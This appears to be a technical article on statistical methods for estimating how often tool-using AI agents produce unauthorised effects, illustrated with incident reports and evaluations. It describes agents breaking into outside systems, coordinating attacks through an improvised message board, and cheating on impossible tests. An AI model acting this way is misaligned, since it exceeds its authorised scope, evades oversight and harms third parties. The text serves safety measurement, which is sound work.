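Runs that start together may share a server fault, which makes them agree more often and makes the hazard appear to rise. For the second row, Zhao therefore compared only runs from different batches. All five models in TH1.0 still had intervals below one doubling. For GPT-5, the estimated shift was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

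The evidence for rising hazards is less clear in the newer TH1.1 data. It disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times or only tasks with estimated ones, and Zhao could not identify the cause. Random errors in human times would normally make the shift look larger, which would hide a rising hazard rather than create the appearance of one.

The data can't verify several assumptions. Runs from different batches may still be correlated, and Zhao's test for extra correlation within batches would usually miss a moderate amount. The comparison assumes that the spread of frailty is the same for short and long tasks, and that METR didn't distort the results by repeating some kinds of task more often. The estimates also depend on the type of success curve METR uses, and Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals.

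The most important assumption is that a task that takes a human eight hours behaves like a one-hour task continued for longer. If this holds, a k above 1 means the hazard rises within a task, as it would if agents' mistakes led to further mistakes. Without this assumption, a k above 1 could mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. METR's data fit both explanations, so they don't establish that agents become riskier as they work, but they do remove the main support for the claim that agents become safer.

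### Observing the same task at several lengths

To separate the two explanations, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, for example the first two, four and eight hours of a 16-hour project. Suppose an agent completes the two-hour version in 81% of runs. If the hazard is constant, it should complete the four-hour version in 66% of runs, the eight-hour version in 43% and the whole project in 19%. Higher rates than these would show that the hazard falls over time, and lower rates would show that it rises. Differences between projects could not cause either result, because every run uses the same project. Researchers could also insert errors into some runs to measure self-conditioning directly.

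Prohibited entries are easier to study in one respect, because a run of 100,000 steps also gives the results for every shorter length if the log shows when the agent entered U. This assumes that the agent does not behave differently when it expects a short run. Repeated runs in the same setting are still needed to tell changing risk from unequal risk. Econometricians have proved that several recorded durations for the same person can separate a changing hazard from a fixed difference between people, and Zhao notes the parallel.

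The company with the risky sites could detect the inequality with a few repeated runs. In single tests of 1,000 steps at 1,000 sites, it would expect about seven entries. It could then restart the agent ten times at each of those seven sites, using a copy of the site where an entry does no harm. If the sites differ as described, the agent enters U in about 55% of these reruns, or 38 out of 70. If all sites are equal and the hazard simply falls during each run, the figure is 0.7%, so the 70 reruns will usually contain no entry or one. The reruns have to be independent, and they may not be if copies of one model share weaknesses or servers. The company should also leave the reruns out of its estimate of the average risk, because it chose those sites for their entries.

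Repeating 1,000-step tests doesn't reveal a hazard that rises later. In the example where the ordinary sites slowly become more dangerous, 10,000 tests of 4,000 steps could not detect the rise. The company could instead use the same 40 million steps for 1,000 tests of 40,000 steps, each at a different site. It would then expect 122 entries with the rising hazard and 49 without it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

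| Test design | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One run at each of many sites | F(H) up to the tested length, for sites like these | Why the pooled hazard changes |
| Many runs at a few sites | Whether those sites differ | The risk at other kinds of site |
| Repeated short runs at many sites | How unequal the sites are | Whether the hazard changes later |
| Repeated long runs at many sites, with entry times | How unequal the sites are and how the hazard changes | Changes after the longest run |

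For deployments no longer than the tests, the design in the first row is sufficient. The other designs matter when the company wants to extrapolate beyond the test length, restart its agents regularly or serve different customers. If the hazard falls during each run, restarting an agent every day returns it to its most dangerous period. If the hazard differs between sites but is constant at each one, restarting makes no difference, and it is better to find the risky sites and withdraw the agent from them.

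A forecast for a longer deployment should average the survival probabilities for each kind of site, weighted by how common each kind will be. If the share of risky sites rises from 1% to 5%, F(100,000) rises from 10% to 14%. The forecast still requires an assumption about how the hazard at each kind of site changes beyond the duration of the longest test.

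## Entry probabilities for language-model agents that use tools

For a language-model agent that reads files, runs commands and sends requests, U consists of logged effects that the operator did not authorise, such as deleting a customer's live database or logging in to another company's server. Logs show whether the agent has entered U, since it has no physical state comparable to a robot's position. U is absorbing because the log entry remains even if someone later reverses the effect.

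This definition works only if the operator writes down the boundary before the run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes seven test runs in which its agents gained unauthorised access to real systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

The estimate of F also depends on how many of the entries are found. If a search finds only half of the runs that entered U, the estimate is half the true value. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a usable rate, because the first stage of the wider search flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and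 in most of the others the agent probably had no way to reach an outside system.

### What counts as a step

A hazard can be interpreted only if the step it refers to is specified. The step could be a tool call (one command or request), a turn (one reply from the model, which may contain several tool calls) or a minute. Suppose one agent completes a task with 100 short commands, each with a hazard of 0.001, and another uses ten long scripts, each with a hazard of 0.005. The second agent's hazard per call is five times as high, but its F for the whole task is 4.9%, compared with 9.5% for the first.

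Measuring exposure to risk in minutes causes a different problem, because it counts time spent waiting for a slow server. Another unit, used in the half-life dispute, is the time a task would take a human. Any of these units can work if the engineers choose one in advance and use it for every agent they compare.

### Competing endings

A run rarely continues until the agent either enters U or reaches the horizon. Usually it ends for another reason, and an agent that has finished its task can no longer enter U in that run. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models this by letting each step end the run in one of three ways:

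- the agent completes the task within its authorised scope, with hazard s;
- it stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a human, with hazard g;
- it produces an effect outside its scope, with hazard e.

Otherwise the run continues, up to a budget of K steps, which replaces the horizon H. In this section, h = s + g + e is the total hazard of the run ending, and only e is the hazard of entering U. If a monitor can halt the run, its hazard is added to h, but a monitor that only observes does not affect the process.

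To enter U at step t, the run must get through t − 1 steps without any ending and then produce the effect. Adding these probabilities over all K steps gives

F(K) = e_1 + (1 − h_1)e_2 + (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)e_3 + … + (1 − h_1)…(1 − h_(K−1))e_K.

Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence. If the hazards are constant, the terms form a geometric series, and

F(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K).

The second factor is the probability that the run ends within K steps, and e/h is the share of endings that are entries.

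That share alone isn't enough to forecast F. With K = 10, no safe stops, and e = s = 0.01, F is 0.091 (Bouke gives 0.092). With e = s = 0.10, F is 0.446. Entries and completions are equally common in both cases, but only 18% of runs end within ten steps in the first case, compared with 89% in the second.

The next table keeps e at 0.001 and changes only the competing endings:

| | F(10) | F(100) | F(1000) |
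|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task (s = 0.04, g = 0.009) | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Impossible task, agent may stop (s = 0, g = 0.009) | 1.0% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Impossible task, agent never stops (s = g = 0) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

An impossible task therefore makes eventual entry certain only if nothing else can end the run. The three cases differ little over ten steps, because about 60% of runs are still going by then even on the solvable task. Bouke also solves the formula for the largest budget that keeps F within a tolerance ε, which is ln(1 − εh/e)/ln(1 − h), rounded down. For a tolerance of 1%, this budget is 13 steps in the first row and 10 in the other two. If ε is at least e/h, any budget is acceptable. These limits assume that the hazards do not change with the budget.

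Competing endings lower the risk of entry in a single run, but not over a deployment in which the agent starts a new solvable task whenever a run ends. If the tasks are independent, the 2% chance of entry applies to each one, and the probability of at least one entry in 100 tasks is 87%. Those tasks take about 2,000 steps in total, and a constant hazard of 0.001 per step over 2,000 steps gives almost the same probability.

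### How easily agents stop

Developers can influence whether an agent stops. Bouke cites *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026), which uses programming tests that contradict the task's specification. An agent can pass them only by cheating. When GPT-5 had the option of flagging a task for a human, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. This drop is consistent with a rise in g, but the new option may also have made the agent less inclined to cheat at all, and the published rates can't distinguish the two effects. Cheating here means violating the specification, which doesn't necessarily have an effect outside the agent's scope.

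The stop hazard can also change within a few turns. Anthropic replayed parts of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems, and inserted a reminder of the task's scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, and 40% when three turns followed. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A constant g would model this agent poorly, as would a Markov chain whose state omits the time since the last reminder.

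In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. The realised g was zero despite these attempts. Bouke therefore recommends logging attempts to stop separately from successful stops.

### Attempts and effects

An agent can try to do something forbidden and fail because it lacks permission. Bouke splits the hazard of entry accordingly:

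e = a × b,

where a is the probability of an out-of-scope attempt at a given step and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect. Both are conditional on the run still going and on the same history, which makes the product exact. Suppose that logs covering 10,000 steps show 60 blocked attempts and 20 that took effect. Then a is 0.8%, b is 25% and e is 0.2%. If the logs recorded only the effects, the engineers would know e but not whether to blame the agent or its permissions.

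The distinction matters most when a test has no entries. A study of reasoning effort in Bouke's audit found no unauthorised tool call in 840 runs, which by the rule of three would limit F to 0.36%. But the test environment blocked the prohibited tools, so b was zero and no attempt could have led to an entry. The agents did probe the rules more often at the highest effort setting. The 0.36% limit would not apply to a deployment with looser permissions.

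*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) has figures for both parts. According to Bouke, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, which is half of the runs with an attempt. If each of those runs contained five independent attempts, a b of 13%, rather than 50%, would produce this result, so figures for whole runs can't be substituted into a formula for single steps.

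Another experiment held b fixed. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found out-of-scope effects in 55% of runs in which a weakened constraint coincided with an opportunity to break it. The rate was 9% or less in the other three combinations of constraint and opportunity. In another test, on high-risk tasks, restoring the original constraint lowered the rate from 62% to zero, although the tools for breaking it still worked. Bouke reads this drop as a change in a alone.

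In practice a and b affect each other. Agents make different attempts depending on which tools they see, and a refusal may lead them to give up, repeat the command or look for a less protected route. Halving b therefore halves e only if the agents' attempts stay the same. Isolation is still a strong control. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

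### Estimating cumulative incidence from logs

If every run has the same budget K, the share of runs that enter U is an unbiased, model-free estimate of F(K). The individual hazards matter when budgets differ between runs or when someone wants to estimate the entry probability for a different budget.

A run that uses up its budget before ending is censored, meaning the engineers know that it had not ended by step K but not what would have happened next. The Aalen–Johansen estimator accounts for this. For each step, it divides the number of entries by the number of runs still going and multiplies the result by the estimated share of runs that get that far. It then adds up these products across all steps.

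Suppose that 100 runs have a budget of five steps and another 100 have a budget of ten. By step 5, ten runs have entered U, 90 have ended in other ways, and 100 are still going. Half of those have reached their limit. Of the 50 that continue, five enter U by step 10. The estimate of F(10) is

10/200 + (100/200) × (5/50) = 10%.

Dividing the 15 entries by the 200 runs gives 7.5%, which is too low because half of the runs could not have reached step 10.

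Completed runs need different treatment from censored ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for survival curves, multiplies the shares of runs that avoid the event at each step. Applying it to entries with completed runs treated as censored amounts to assuming that those runs would otherwise have continued at the same risk. For the solvable task in the earlier table, this would put F(1000) near 63% instead of 2%.

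The design of the test must also determine when runs are censored. If a supervisor ends the runs that look dangerous and records them as censored, the remaining runs are safer than average and the estimated entry probability is too low. An agent that knows its budget may change its behaviour as it nears the limit. The estimate then remains valid for the tested budget, but applying it to another budget requires knowing how the hazards would change.

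### What published tests record

Bouke checked 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of multi-step agents, published from January 2025 to September 2026, for the information this calculation needs. None of the evaluations had released all of it.

| Property of the evaluation | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the specification | 87 |
| Treats safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
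| Does both of these | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from effects, at least partly | 23 |
| Releases step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |
| Does not separate an exhausted budget from failure | 79 |
| Does not make clear whether the agent knows its budget | 90 |

The evaluations used 17 units for a step. The study of reasoning effort came closest to meeting the requirements. It released all 840 runs, counted each turn as a step, and distinguished blocked calls and exhausted budgets, but it did not record safe stops.

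The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Bouke designed the model, and one auditor made the first extraction. A second reader checked 30 of the evaluations and agreed with the auditor on the unit of a step in only half of them. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those with step-by-step records. Even if every unclear answer is counted in an evaluation's favour, no evaluation with step-by-step records meets all the conditions.

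Incident reports are even less suitable for estimating F, because people write them after something has gone wrong. They rarely include the number of similar runs that ended safely or of attempts the environment blocked. They do suggest where the risk is concentrated. In six of the 22 incidents, the agent could not have completed the task within its authorised scope, and in 13 it carried on instead of stopping. Open internet access from a supposedly isolated environment contributed to 19. But without comparable runs that ended safely, one can't tell how much any of these conditions raises the risk.

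### A ratio of 47 that is not a hazard ratio

One incident report allows a comparison between tasks that models had solved before and tasks that none had. In 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI used a shared software service as an unauthorised message board, and many went on to attack another company's systems. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI states that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

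If D tasks were discussed, the share of the 198 never-solved tasks that were discussed is 0.93D/198, and the share of the 700 solved tasks that were discussed is 0.07D/700. Bouke divides the first share by the second. D cancels, and the ratio is about 47, provided that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

The ratio of 47 is per task, not per step, so it doesn't show that an agent was 47 times as likely to turn to the board at each step of a never-solved task. Agents probably spend many more steps on tasks they can't solve. Suppose the hazard of posting is 0.001 per step on every task, but solved tasks take ten steps and unsolved ones run for 500. The probabilities of at least one post are then 1% and 39%, a ratio of almost 40.

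OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. Bouke reads from OpenAI's chart that participation rose from about zero at the three lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest. Longer exposure may therefore explain part of the 47. The messages may also explain part of it, since one post about a task can prompt others. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish the number of steps on each task and the step at which each agent first used the board.

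### Hazards fitted to agent runs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) estimates hazards per step, though for a harmless event. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claimed a small reward, which ended the run, or waited for a larger one. The dataset contains 84,540 runs from eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, under 64 combinations of conditions.

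Their regression has the form

log(h_t/(1 − h_t)) = α_t + the effects of the model and the conditions,

where h_t is the hazard of a claim at step t. Each step has its own α_t, so the regression doesn't assume a constant hazard. There is only one way for a run to end early, and all other runs stop at step 20 by design, so Kaplan–Meier curves are appropriate here.

The hazard was far from constant. The paper reports a claim rate of 6.2% at the start and 17.6% by the end. If the initial rate refers to the first step, the later hazard averaged about 0.7% per step, roughly a ninth of the first. Extrapolating from the first step alone would have given a forecast of 72% by the end. Differences between models (frailty) probably explain some of the drop, since Bogdanov and colleagues identify certain models that were especially likely to claim early.

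A claim was a permitted choice, so these rates do not estimate F for any prohibited region. The method would also need far more data for rare entries. Bogdanov and colleagues had about 14,000 claims, but an event with an F(20) of 0.01% would occur about eight times in the same number of runs, which is too few to determine 20 separate values of α_t.

A companion paper, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), calculates 95% intervals for the survival curve S(t) with Greenwood's formula. The formula estimates the variance of S(t) as S(t)² multiplied by the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the steps so far, where n is the number of runs still going at a step and d is the number that end there with a claim. It assumes that runs are independent. In half of the conditions tested by Bogdanov and colleagues, agents could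 see what their peers had done, which had almost no effect on the overall claim rate. That doesn't establish independence, because the rate would also stay the same if groups of agents tended to claim together or wait together.

### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives one of the few counts with a clear denominator. AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, but only the number of runs with at least one matters for F.

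Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, runs from about 4.5% to 14%. AISI's figures also allow a rough breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
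| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, the expected number would have been about 26.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are valid only for independent runs, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If this dependence doubled the variance, the overall interval would widen to about 3.6% to 18%.

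The 8.2% figure comes from a test and is not the rate at which deployed agents do such things. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was to break into a simulated network, and in some runs a faulty prompt made this appear impossible to the agent within the intended scope. The models were not commercially available in these configurations. AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

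The test setting can change the result greatly. In a simulation that Anthropic built after its own incidents, where the task had no solution within the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in its cybersecurity test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions of its public product. Neither number can be used to convert AISI's 8.2% into a deployment rate, because the models and tasks differ. Estimating F for a deployment requires testing the same agent with the tools, permissions, filters and tasks it will have there.

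### Many copies of one agent

A company may run thousands of copies of the same agent at once. If each has the same entry probability F and they are independent, the probability that at least one of N copies enters U is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With F = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this is 63%.

Without independence, the same F allows a wide range of answers. The probability can't be lower than F, because it includes the case in which one particular copy enters. By Boole's inequality, it can't exceed NF, or 1 if NF is larger. For 1,000 copies with an F of 0.1%:

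| How the copies depend on each other | Probability of at least one entry | Average number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| All enter U together or none does | 0.1% | 1 |
| On one day in 100, each copy has a 10% risk; otherwise none | 1% | 1 |
| Independent | 63% | 1 |
| Exactly one copy enters every time | 100% | 1 |

Copies of one model share their weights, so a prompt that misleads one is likely to mislead others. They may also work on the same task or depend on the same faulty server. The second row represents such a common cause. For a given F, the probability that any copy enters U is lower than under independence, but on a bad day an average of 100 copies enter. Operators who can handle one entry at a time may be unable to handle 100 at once. Forecasts of the worst response among many queries also treat the answers as independent, so the same caution applies to them.

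Communication differs because it can change F. Suppose the 1,000 copies are independent until one enters U and posts its method where the others can read it, and half of the others then enter U too. The probability of at least one entry is still 63%, since the copies communicate only after the first entry, but the average copy's F rises from 0.1% to about 32%. Putting 32% into the formula would give practically 100% instead of 63%, so the formula shouldn't be used with an F measured among communicating agents. If the agents exchange passwords or partial solutions before the first entry, the probability of at least one entry rises too.

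The agents in OpenAI's incident shared weights and communicated with each other. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise describes the attack as coordinated through the board. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made all copies of the main model more likely to use one. Treating the 1,200 agents as independent runs would give an estimated 58% probability of joining, plus or minus about three percentage points. But the agents took part in a single connected event, and in another test of the same size, perhaps no agent would start an attack.

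N copies of an agent also can't be treated as a single agent with N times the step budget. For the solvable task in the earlier example, 100 independent copies with ten steps each have a 55% chance of at least one entry. One agent with 1,000 steps has a 2% chance, because its run ends once it finishes the task. Bouke treats the idea that shared findings act like a larger budget as a hypothesis, to be tested by comparing groups of agents with and without a common channel at the same total number of steps.

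For such tests, Bouke proposes recording which runs share a task or a group, and calculating intervals by resampling whole groups rather than single runs. If 1,000 runs form ten groups whose members communicate freely, the interval then reflects ten independent observations. Even if no agent in any group entered U, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an entry in a new group would still be about 26%.
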